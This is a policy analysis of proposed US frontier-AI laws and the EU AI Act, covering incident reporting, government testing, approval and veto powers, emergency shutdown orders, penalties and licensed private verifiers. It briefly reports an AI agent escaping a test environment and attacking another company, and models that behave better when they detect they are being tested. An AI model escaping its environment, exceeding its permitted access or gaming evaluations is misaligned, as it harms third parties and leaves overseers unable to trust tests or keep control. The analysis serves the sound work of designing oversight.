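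The Hugging Face breach shows how much the reporting deadline could matter. Hugging Face described the attack publicly five days before OpenAI disclosed that its own agent was responsible. If OpenAI had already known this when Hugging Face published, a 72-hour deadline would have required it to tell the regulator at least two days before its public disclosure. A 15-day deadline could have expired ten days after that disclosure.

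Three days may be too short for a developer to work out what happened, but FRONTIER requires little in the first report. The developer must give the date, describe the incident, explain why it qualifies and state whether it involved internal use, but can amend the report later. The Under Secretary could require more by regulation, but doesn't have to.

More seriously, the bill doesn't define "loss of control". If an agent breaks out of a test environment and attacks another company, most people would call that a loss of control. But OpenAI's test had prompted its models to find and exploit security flaws, so a developer might argue that its agent had followed instructions in the wrong place. In 2022, Congress required cyberattacks on critical infrastructure to be reported within 72 hours and left the details to an agency. Four years later, the definition of a reportable incident was still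 unsettled.

Developers with poor monitoring might also report less, because the reporting period begins only when they learn of an incident. A company that records everything its agents do will find more escapes than one that checks a small sample. If the Under Secretary treated a high number of reports as evidence that a company is dangerous, developers would have a reason to monitor less closely.

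The reports would stay confidential. From 2028, Congress would get a yearly summary with the companies' names removed, but the bill's reporting rules don't require the Under Secretary to warn other developers. If one company's model found a way out of a widely used test environment, its competitors might keep using that environment for months.

### Access to records and staff

Developers choose what to put in their incident reports, so officials would need to see logs and talk to the engineers involved to check them. FRONTIER gives that kind of access to the developers' private auditors and verifiers, but it doesn't let the Under Secretary issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce documents or testify. If a developer reported that a model had left its test environment for two hours and done no damage, the Under Secretary could ask for the logs, but the developer could refuse. The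 US Attorney General could demand them in a lawsuit, but would first need enough evidence to bring one.

In 2022 the U.S. Department of Homeland Security created the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had no subpoena power, to study major cyberattacks. Microsoft cooperated with the board's inquiry into a 2023 breach of its email service, and the resulting report found serious failures in the company's security. This shows that voluntary cooperation can work, at least when a company is already under public pressure. But the board had no basis in statute, and in January 2025 the department dismissed its members while they were investigating the hacking of American phone companies. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, has both a statute and subpoena power.

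Employees are another source of information. FRONTIER lets anyone, including a developer's own staff, report an incident confidentially. But its sponsors left out the whistleblower protections in their June draft, so the bill itself would not stop a company from firing an employee for making a report. SB 53 protects some employees in California. Connecticut's frontier AI law concentrates on internal channels for reporting risks and on protecting whistleblowers, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam in *United States*.

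This is probably FRONTIER's largest weakness as a source of information. An official who can't demand documents depends on the developer's honesty, the work of firms the developer pays, and employees willing to risk their jobs.

### Direct testing

Officials can learn some things only by testing the model themselves, and what they can learn depends on their access. With an ordinary customer's access, they can see whether the model's safeguards make it refuse a dangerous request. If the developer switches the safeguards off, they can see what the model could do for someone who had got around them. With the weights, they could also retrain the model or study its internal workings, but each extra copy of the weights is another that a foreign government could steal.

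Federal review of frontier models is currently voluntary for developers. President Trump's June 2026 executive order called for a framework under which they could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. The American AI Security Act would instead require a 30-day review by the National Security Agency, which could be extended by another 30 days. According to MeriTalk, developers would also have to disclose information about a model's training, safety tests and release plans. The agency would look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, but that list doesn't include a model's tendency to escape human control.

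The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let officials ask for more, including a model's code, training data and weights. Like the American AI Security Act, it mainly aims to examine models before they reach the market. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes it as forcing developers to submit models for testing before they can sell them. But a company can use a model to write code or run research for months before offering it to anyone else.

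The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally, according to Hashim and colleagues. FRONTIER and the MONITOR Act would instead rely on private verifiers. Amodei later proposed something similar to SAFE's evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), whose principles for legislation include independent evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He also wants companies to assess a model's risks before they begin training it.

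Evaluators who work inside a company can test a model without moving its weights to a government computer. They can also ask an engineer why a result looks odd and get an answer the same day, and they may hear about a problem long before it appears in a report. For similar reasons, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants. But evaluators who spend every day with a company's staff may come to see things the company's way.

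Tests are harder to schedule for internal use than for release, because release happens on a particular day while internal use usually begins gradually. Engineers may try out an unfinished model while its training continues, and a later version may have abilities that the tested one lacked. Requiring evaluators to approve every version would hold up ordinary work, but if they tested only the finished model, staff could already have been using a dangerous one for weeks. A workable rule might require a test before a model gets access to the company's code or the internet, and another after any large jump in ability.

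Even with full access, testers can more easily show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If a model fails to help design a pathogen in a test, the testers may have asked the wrong questions. Some models can also distinguish tests from ordinary use and behave better during tests.

Compulsory testing also needs enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a blueprint for frontier AI rules, warns that a testing requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. But it points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so relying on government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from nothing.

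### The powers of the EU's AI Office

The European Union's AI Office already has legal powers to demand information and test models. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. The AI Office can then ask for the technical documentation the AI Act requires and any other information it needs to check compliance. A company that refuses or gives misleading answers risks a fine.

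The AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the documents aren't enough to determine whether the company is complying, or if it needs to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU. An alert from the scientific panel can prompt such an investigation. The office can demand access through the model's interface or by other technical means, including access to source code, and it can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. Companies can release a model without waiting for an evaluation, so this power is closer to inspection than to pre-release approval.

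Under the AI Act, companies must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines that depend on the harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, and ten days for a death. This seems more sensible than a single deadline, although a company may not know at first which category an incident belongs in.

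The duties on developers began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By December 2026, the enforcement powers had been in force for only four months, too short a time to show how well they work against a company that resists. The powers are weakest for models that a company uses only internally, because most of the Act's duties apply only to models placed on the EU market.

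### Who sets the standards

The simplest standard is the computing threshold that decides which models a law covers.

| Law | Who can change the threshold | Direction | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | Government Operations Agency | Up or down | Approval by the Board of Frontier Models |
| SB 53 | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology | Up or down | Ordinary legislation |
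| FRONTIER, July text | Under Secretary | Up only | Public comment and the courts |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Up or down | The European Parliament or the member states' governments can object |

SB 1047 would have required the agency to issue new regulations every year from January 2027, subject to the board's approval. Neither body could have changed a threshold alone. This would have protected developers from sudden changes, but if the two had disagreed on a new threshold, the old one would have stayed in place even if both thought it was wrong.

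FRONTIER lets the Under Secretary raise thresholds but not lower them, even though following its instructions could require a lower one. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level that best covers the models and developers that pose a catastrophic risk and leaves out those that don't. They must review the thresholds at least every two years, and an increase can't take effect until 180 days after the final rule.

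Deciding how safe a model must be is harder than deciding which models to cover. SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and a judge would have decided what that meant when the attorney general sued. This standard is flexible, but a developer might not learn what the law required until it lost a case. FRONTIER's standard is whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and it would leave that judgement mostly to private verifiers.

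The July text lets the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but these wouldn't necessarily set a standard for the models themselves. For example, the Under Secretary could require every developer to state how much help with biological weapons it would tolerate from a model. One developer might then promise to withhold any model that helped a biology student make such weapons, while another might withhold only a model that helped an expert. Hashim and colleagues find no binding federal safety standards in the November revision, so the revision would leave this difference in place.

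Under the SAFE AI Act draft, the government would set safety standards that the models themselves must meet. Developers could no longer pass by following a weak framework of their own, and officials could compare companies using the same test. But a mistake in the government's standard would affect every developer at once. In her office's announcement of the outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs describes the bill as "built to adapt as the technology changes". It would need to adapt, since nobody yet knows how to write a reliable test for some of these risks.

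### How courts review the rules

After taking public comments on a rule, a federal agency usually must respond to the important ones and explain the final version. FRONTIER's 180-day deadline could lead the agency to rush its explanation, and a company can ask a court to strike down a rule that the agency has not properly justified.

Courts also check whether Congress gave the agency the power to make the rule. From 1984, under *Chevron*, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means, though they can still find an agency's reading persuasive. If Congress has expressly left a choice to the agency, the court checks that the agency stayed within its authority and gave good reasons.

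This makes the wording of an AI law more important. FRONTIER doesn't define "loss of control" or direct the Under Secretary to define it, so a judge would decide whether an escape from a test environment counts. But the bill does direct the Under Secretary to set the computing threshold, so a court would probably accept a well-explained increase. Courts also still tend to respect an agency's technical findings, such as whether a test showed that a model could help make a nerve agent.

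It is less clear whether the Under Secretary could use the minimum requirements for frameworks to set a maximum level of biological risk for every developer. The government could argue that a "minimum requirement" for a framework can include its thresholds. Developers could reply that the bill refers to thresholds "utilized by such developer", which suggests that each company chooses its own. They could also cite the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, which calls the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority "narrow". The developers would have a good chance of winning. Congress could avoid the dispute by stating whether the Under Secretary can set the thresholds.

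A rule may also stay open to challenge for a long time. In *Corner Post v. Federal Reserve* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the usual six-year limit for suing over a federal rule starts when the rule first harms the company that sues. A developer founded in 2032 could therefore challenge a rule from 2027, unless the AI law sets a shorter deadline.

### Limits on growth and human oversight

The SAFE AI Act draft would also let CAISI regulate how fast models improve. Hashim and colleagues quote provisions that would let CAISI make developers specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". They think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train their successors without real human involvement. The concern is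 that such systems could improve faster than anyone could test them.

A limit on capabilities restricts the right thing, but compliance is hard to measure. For example, CAISI might prohibit a developer from more than doubling the length of the software tasks its models can complete in any four-month period, which would still allow an eightfold increase in a year. But a model's score might double on one set of tasks and triple on another, and a developer could choose tests that made its progress look slow. A developer might also discover only after training that a model had exceeded the limit.

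Officials can measure inputs such as computing power more easily. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes a proposal from Newsom's government to cap the computing power a company can use for AI research done by AI systems. Developers would know in advance whether they were complying. But if better software let each chip do three times as much useful research, a fixed cap would allow three times as much progress. Officials would also have to distinguish such research from an engineer's ordinary use of a coding assistant, which may run on the same chips.

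Amodei's essay suggests a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company can use a powerful new model to develop its successors. This is easy to check if evaluators work inside the company, and it gives them time to run tests. It wouldn't limit how large each improvement could be.

Compliance with human oversight requirements is similarly hard to measure. An engineer who approves 500 changes a day written by an AI system is technically overseeing it but may not understand any of them. CAISI would need to specify what the person has to review, how much time they have and whether they can stop the work. Evaluators inside the company could check whether the company met those requirements.

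Congress would probably have to give CAISI explicit authority to impose these limits. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic and political importance, and slowing a whole industry would surely qualify. The quoted wording helps because it names the power directly. Under that wording, developers would apparently propose the bounds, so Congress should specify whether CAISI can reject a proposal and set its own.

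The draft's timetable may be a greater problem than its wording. Wiblin thinks fully automated AI research might become possible as early as the summer of 2027. Even if the bill became law in January 2027, most of its measures would not start until 18 months later, in July 2028. If automated research does become possible that early and the growth limits are among the delayed measures, CAISI would gain the power to slow it about a year after companies could begin it.

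## Powers to block, suspend and penalise

Officials who learn that a model is dangerous need the legal power to stop it, and the bills provide that power at different stages. Under pre-release approval, a developer can't release a model until the government agrees. Under a veto, the developer can release the model unless the government objects after a test. An emergency order can stop a model that customers or the developer's own staff are already using.

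| Proposal | Power | Trigger | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, 2024 | Review before release | Planned release of a frontier model | AI Safety Review Office, Commerce |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Planned release of an advanced model | Regulator in Commerce |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Veto and emergency order | A model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Commerce Secretary |
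| FRONTIER Act, July text | Emergency order | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Power to block | A dangerous model | Federal government |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Order to slow or shut down a system | Certain emergencies | Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials |

### Approval before release

The MONITOR Act would create what Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing regime, in which no developer could release an advanced model without approval. According to Broadband Breakfast, Jayapal's charter framework would also require federal approval for high-risk systems, and developers would have to show in isolated government testing facilities that these systems are safe.

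Requiring approval puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a model stays unreleased if its tests are inconclusive. Under an emergency power, inconclusive tests give the government no grounds to act. This is a good reason to prefer approval for a technology whose tests can miss dangers, but the law then has to specify what a developer must prove. The standard could be that the model gives a biology student no more help with a weapon than a search engine does, or that its safeguards held for 500 hours against expert attackers. It can't be that testers found no way to misuse the model, because they nearly always find one. Without a specific standard, the regulator could refuse or approve almost anything.

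Senator Schiff, MONITOR's author, argued in October that voluntary safeguards can't last because a company that takes time over safety falls behind its rivals. He called this a "collective action problem", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Requiring approval addresses this problem by making every developer in the American market wait, although it would not slow a foreign developer that sells elsewhere. Critics say a licence can also keep new competitors out.

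Much of the regulator's workload would depend on how the law treats updates. Developers change their models every few weeks, and a small change in training can remove a safeguard. If every update needed approval, the regulator would spend most of its time on harmless ones, but if updates were exempt, a developer could get a cautious version approved and then alter it.

A developer that was refused approval could normally sue, and a court would decide whether the refusal was arbitrary. Even if the developer won, the court would usually send the decision back to the regulator instead of approving the model. A frontier model may lead the market for only a few months, so winning a case after a year would be worth little.

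### A veto after a failed test

Under the SAFE AI Act draft, the Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government evaluators inside the company could report a failed test the same day. A developer whose model met the government's standards would apparently need no further permission.

In practice, a veto works almost like a licensing requirement if the developer must wait for a test to finish and the government can take as long as it likes. The veto is a lighter power only if the test has a deadline.

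The November revision of FRONTIER would also let the government block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal standards to judge them against. Officials would have to justify each decision separately, and a developer could fairly complain that it could not know the limit in advance.

FRONTIER's July text contains no veto. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that it left the release of seriously threatening models "in the hands of the developers". That is ordinarily true, but the emergency power covers a model's development and internal use, so the Secretary could use it before release if they found an imminent catastrophic risk.

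### When the regulator misses its deadline

OpenAI's blueprint for frontier AI rules centres on a compulsory CAISI evaluation before release. Fatima Faisal Khan, who reviewed the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology in June 2026, pointed out that CAISI could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

CAISI's capacity would then affect how many models were released without a finished test. Suppose five developers each release six models a year, and each evaluation occupies one team for 30 days. Two teams could complete 24 of the 30 evaluations, so six models would be released before their tests were finished. If the law required approval instead, those six would wait, and the queue would grow by six each year. Developers would have a stronger incentive to complain about the queue than anyone would have to complain about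 six untested models. They would complain loudly, and Congress might well pay for a third team.

Developers could also deliberately make CAISI miss more deadlines by releasing their models in the same week or handing over records late.

American merger law has a partial solution. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and normally wait 30 days before completing it. If officials ask for more information during that time, the companies generally have to wait until 30 days after they supply it. An AI law could similarly pause the review period while a developer withheld access, but the American AI Security Act provides only a 30-day extension.

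Approval without a deadline has the opposite weakness, because an official can block a model by doing nothing. A developer can ask a federal court to order an overdue decision, but courts often tolerate delays at busy agencies. A sensible law would probably set a deadline, allow one extension with written reasons, and require approval only for models that crossed a defined danger threshold in earlier tests.

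### Emergency orders

The July text of FRONTIER, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets out the most detailed emergency power. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model in two stages.

| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Written finding, with facts and reasons |
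| Developer's chance to respond | Notice and time to fix the problem, unless the risk is too urgent | A hearing beforehand, if the developer asked for one in time |
| Length | Up to 45 days | 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
| Publication | Not required | Required, with redactions |
| Court review | Constitutional claims only, until there is a final order | Federal district court in Washington, D.C. |

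The trigger, an imminent catastrophic risk, is easier to meet than it sounds. The bill defines it as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Read literally, this covers a present risk of a disaster that is still a long way off. A model that could help someone build a weapon next year arguably poses that risk today. Developers would reply that the power is meant for emergencies, and the courts would have to decide.

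At a hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define this phrase, but federal contracting rules use it to mean enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is less than the "more likely than not" standard of ordinary civil cases. A low standard makes sense for a short order, because people could die while the government waits for certainty. It is harder to defend letting the Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary chooses, decide whether the Secretary's own evidence is adequate.

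The deadlines are tight. A developer has ten days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and reach a decision. If both take all their time, the Secretary has five days left to issue any final order before the provisional order lapses. If the Secretary doesn't decide in time, the provisional order lapses after 45 days, no final order can replace it, and the Secretary can't issue another provisional order unless the facts have materially changed. A backlog at the department could therefore allow a dangerous model back into use.

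A developer can apply at any time to have an order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. If the Secretary does not answer, the order stays in force until it would have lapsed anyway.

The bill also gives the Secretary a reason not to publish methods for judging these risks. If the Secretary has published methods that bear on a case, a technical assessment must apply them before the final finding, but a Secretary who has published none can skip that step.

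Once an order is final, the developer can challenge it in court. The judge must set a schedule within ten days, but the order normally stays in force during the case. The court can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, so a judge who merely disagreed about the danger would have to leave it in place. The developer then has 30 days to appeal.

An order can restrict part of a model's use. For example, the Secretary could suspend access for anonymous users or require a particular safeguard without cutting off a hospital that relies on the model. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers fine-tuned versions and new models trained largely on the original's outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid it by renaming the model. But it binds only the developer, related companies and people who knowingly act with them, so it would not apply to an unrelated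 person who had already downloaded the weights.

**The AI Kill Switch Act.** Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to write rules requiring companies to keep the ability to stop their systems. That requirement would be useful in any of the bills, because an order is of little use if the company can't carry it out. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the department could order a shutdown only in certain emergencies. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, so the department might learn of one too late for a shutdown to help. Under FRONTIER, by contrast, the Secretary could act on a worrying test result before anything had gone wrong.

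**Anthropic's draft.** Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the department would need to show that the model could soon cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, the same scale of harm FRONTIER uses. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

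Going to court need not be slow if Commerce has its evidence ready, because judges can issue temporary orders within hours. It would also make it much harder for an administration to punish a company it disliked. But a judge with no technical staff might hesitate to switch off a valuable product because of a disputed test, and the developer would have better lawyers and more data than the government. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed so far has caused damage or deaths on the scale in the draft. Commerce could still act on a risk before it caused such harm, but it would have no past disaster on that scale to show the judge.

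Amodei's later outline, published on 30 November, appears to go further than his company's draft. Common Dreams reports that the outline calls for independent safety testing, with government authority to block models deemed unsafe. It would also require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models.

The November recommendations from California Governor Gavin Newsom's expert group would require companies to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The leading federal bills would leave stronger state laws in place, so a developer might face orders from either government. A state shutdown power would be valuable if a federal Secretary refused to act. But a developer may find it hard to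 switch off a model in California alone, so the state could disrupt a national service on weak evidence.

### Penalties

| Violation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER: a large developer operates a frontier model without registering | $10,000 a day |
| FRONTIER: a developer breaks the rules on frameworks, reports or verifiers | $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER: a company defies an emergency order | $10 million a day |
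| FRONTIER: a person wilfully defies an emergency order | $1 million and ten years in prison |
| AI Kill Switch Act: ordinary violation | $2 million a day |
| AI Kill Switch Act: a company defies an emergency order | $20 million a day |

Whether these fines would deter a company depends on its revenue. A developer enters FRONTIER's top tier with revenue above $5 billion over three years, or about $4.6 million a day. A fine of $10 million a day would be more than twice that. A company with ten times the revenue would take in about $46 million a day and could afford to defy an order for weeks, at least if the model earned most of that revenue. The threat of prison for its executives would probably deter it more than the fine.

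The European Union can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $46 million a day in revenue, 3% is about $500 million, and FRONTIER's daily fine would take 50 days to reach that amount. An American bill could combine a fine based on turnover, which is better for punishing a past violation, with a daily fine, which gives a company a reason to stop an ongoing one.

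FRONTIER's penalty of $10,000 a day for failing to register is too low to matter to the companies it covers. A company must have spent at least $1 billion on AI to be covered, and it would owe only $3.65 million for staying off the register for a year.

The US Attorney General would have to sue to collect the fine for defying an order. The bill makes this relatively easy, since the company can't use the case to challenge the validity of a final order, and the court must order compliance once the government shows a violation. But if the Attorney General chose not to sue, the order could go unenforced. State attorneys general can enforce FRONTIER's reporting rules but not its emergency orders.

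Other proposals add personal or civil liability. Jayapal's framework would make executives certify their company's safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, which would give them a reason to ask about bad test results. SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as breaking into another company's computers.

### One model under MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE

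Suppose a company in FRONTIER's top tier finishes training a model called Kestrel on 1 March. Its engineers immediately start using Kestrel to write code, and the company plans to release it on 1 May. On 10 June, a university researcher finds a short prompt that bypasses the model's safeguards and gets detailed help with a dangerous pathogen. Assume at first that every part of each bill is in force.

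| Date | MONITOR | FRONTIER, July text | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March: internal use begins | The approval requirement applies only to release | Private verifier monitors internal use; Secretary can suspend it in an emergency | Government evaluators test Kestrel first; Secretary has emergency power |
| 1 May: planned release | Regulator must approve | Company publishes a report and releases Kestrel | Secretary can block release if Kestrel seems unacceptably dangerous |
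| 10 June: dangerous finding | Government must reconsider a model it approved | Verifier refers an imminent risk to the Secretary, who can suspend Kestrel | Secretary can order a halt |

In March, SAFE would protect the public most. If Kestrel could already sabotage the company's code or escape onto the internet, evaluators would have a chance to find out before it had access to either. MONITOR's approval would come two months later.

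By 1 May, an official could keep Kestrel from the public under either MONITOR or SAFE. Testers might still miss the problem, because they might not think of the researcher's prompt. The July text of FRONTIER would rely on the company's judgement and its verifier's assessments, and the November revision would add a power to block.

On 10 June, the speed of a response under FRONTIER would depend heavily on the verifier. The researcher's discovery isn't obviously a "critical safety incident", because nobody has stolen the weights or suffered harm, and Kestrel has neither escaped nor deceived its developer, so the company might have no duty to report it within 72 hours. The verifier must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, but that period starts only when the verifier decides that the risk exists. A smaller developer would have no verifier, so the government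 might learn of the problem from the news.

If the verifier reached its decision on 10 June and referred the case on 13 June, the Secretary could issue a provisional order that day without warning the company. The company would have until 23 June to ask for a hearing. If it waited until then, the Secretary would have until 23 July to decide and until 28 July to make the order final. A final order issued on 24 July would last until 22 October unless the Secretary renewed or lifted it. No judge could review the evidence until 24 July, nearly six weeks after the model's suspension. This may be acceptable for a pathogen, but it would severely penalise a company if the researcher turned out to be wrong. The company could, however, apply earlier to have the order lifted.

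Under MONITOR, officials would have to reverse their own decision. They might do so quickly, since they would already know the model well. But they might also be reluctant to admit a mistake, and the company would cite their approval as evidence that the model was safe. After an order, SAFE's evaluators could check from inside the company that staff had stopped using Kestrel.

SAFE's emergency orders would be available almost immediately after the bill became law, Hashim and colleagues report, but the evaluators may be among the measures delayed for 18 months. If the bill passed in January 2027 and the company trained Kestrel that March, the Secretary could halt Kestrel but might have no evaluators inside the company to report that a halt was needed.

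FRONTIER has a similar gap. Its emergency power would apply as soon as the bill became law, because it has no separate start date. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the incident reporting system, and developers already in the top tier would have to hire a verifier within a year of the first verifier with spare capacity getting its licence. Under both bills, the government would get the power to stop a model long before it had a reliable way of knowing when to use that power. Congress could narrow the gap by requiring developers to report dangerous test results, as well as incidents, from the first day.

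### The interventions of 2026

The federal government has already stopped a frontier model without any of these laws. President Trump's June 2026 executive order only invited developers to give the government early access to new models and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. Both returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events and concludes that they amount to licensing in practice.

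Export law is an odd tool for this purpose. Congress designed it to control what foreigners can obtain, and its rules can treat it as an export when a foreign national in the United States is given access to controlled technology. A company that can't check the nationality of millions of users may therefore have to withdraw a product from everyone. Rep. Ted Lieu's office complained that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" against models with advanced hacking abilities, and presented the AI Kill Switch Act as the remedy.

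But Lieu's bill might not have covered Fable 5 either. It applies to systems with at least $500 million in revenue in the previous year, and Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. Homeland Security could have acted only if the law counted all versions of Claude as one system. A revenue test makes little sense for an emergency power, because a new model may be most dangerous in its first week.

The evidence that the models were dangerous enough to withdraw is incomplete. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on an earlier model in the series, Claude Mythos Preview. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much the model improved at finding them in practice. This supports some concern about the later models, but not necessarily withdrawing them completely.

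One argument is that the government now licenses models without a statute, because developers can reasonably expect to be penalised if they refuse its requests. No law requires OpenAI to delay a release because an official asks, but it had just seen a competitor lose its two best products, so it had a strong reason to agree. A request backed by that kind of threat works much like a licence condition. The counter-argument is that a real licensing system applies to everyone, and two interventions in one summer don't prove that every developer must now ask permission. OpenAI may also have agreed with officials that a gradual release was safer.

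The public can't easily tell which account is right. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the administration would not disclose how the review system worked. So a developer deciding whether to release a model has no published standard to consult, and its customers and competitors have none either.

### Should Congress put this power into law?

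Congress could at least require the government to give reasons for its orders. Export law exempts most decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and court review. Under FRONTIER, the Secretary would have had to tell Anthropic the preliminary basis for an order, send Congress a copy within three days and, if Anthropic had asked for a hearing, show the company the information behind the decision. A statute would also give later administrations a procedure to follow and developers some idea of what to expect.

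The improvement would be smaller than it appears. The June withdrawal lasted 19 days, less than half the 45 days that FRONTIER allows for a provisional order, so the Secretary could have used such an order to keep the models off the market for the same period without publishing anything or facing a court challenge to the evidence. Congress could fix this by letting a judge review a provisional order after a week or so, while leaving the order in force.

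FRONTIER would also make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt. This clause seems meant to prevent a repeat of June, but officials could probably still use export law if they said they were protecting military secrets or keeping technology from China. They would then face stricter rules when responding to an imminent catastrophe than when restricting a model for these other reasons.

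In July, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, wrote that the Great American AI Act should not pass as drafted, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal authority would be "an excellent first step". MONITOR and SAFE have since come closer to the bill he described.

Opponents of these powers have good reasons for concern. There are no agreed tests for the worst risks, so a statute could give legal force to poor ones that might last for years, whereas an informal system can change within a week. A formal power to approve models could also tempt a president to favour some companies over others, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* Congress can't stop the president from firing officials who refuse to go along.

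Presidents already have this power, which weakens that last objection. In June the administration used export law, which Congress wrote for other purposes, to take two models off the market, with little prospect of court review. A statute that set a published standard and required written reasons and an early hearing before a judge would leave a president less room to misuse the power than export law does, as long as it also barred the use of export law for decisions about a model's safety.

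## Private verifiers licensed by the government

Under the July text of FRONTIER, an independent verification organization (IVO) could issue the warning that leads the government to suspend a model. An IVO is a private firm that the government licenses but the model's developer chooses and pays. Hashim and colleagues report that the MONITOR Act and Trahan's November revision of FRONTIER also rely on IVOs.

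Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, traces the idea to April 2023, when the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them. The nonprofit Fathom, which sponsored California's SB 813, also claims credit for the idea. Supporters argue that a private verifier can adopt a better test within weeks, without waiting for a new law or rule. Fathom (2026) adds in its statement on FRONTIER that the government can revoke the licence of a verifier that does poor work.

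### From licence to report

The July text, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would require each firm applying for a licence to send the Under Secretary a plan describing its tests, how it would keep them up to date, who would carry them out and how it would check that a developer had fixed a weakness. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the firm is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate to ensure acceptable risk mitigation in the models it assesses. An honest official might struggle to find a plan adequate, because nobody has reliable tests for some of these risks.

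Each developer in the top tier would then choose a licensed IVO and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safety framework, management, monitoring and fixes were adequate, including for models the developer uses only internally. The IVO would have to report at least every six months, and each report would start a series of deadlines.

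| Latest day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time |
| 14 | The developer tells the IVO what it has done, or plans to do, about the recommendations |
| 21 | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough |
| 30 | The developer sends the Under Secretary a summary with the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report |

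Both recipients receive the report at the same time, so the developer can't get the IVO to soften the final version before officials read it. But the bill doesn't stop an IVO from showing the developer a draft.

Developers in the top two tiers would also need a yearly audit by someone with relevant experience, though not a licence. The audit would check only whether a company follows its own framework. If a framework promises that two biologists will spend a week testing each new model, the auditor would check that they did, and the IVO would judge whether that was enough. A company in the middle tier could pass its audit every year even if no outsider had ever judged its framework adequate.

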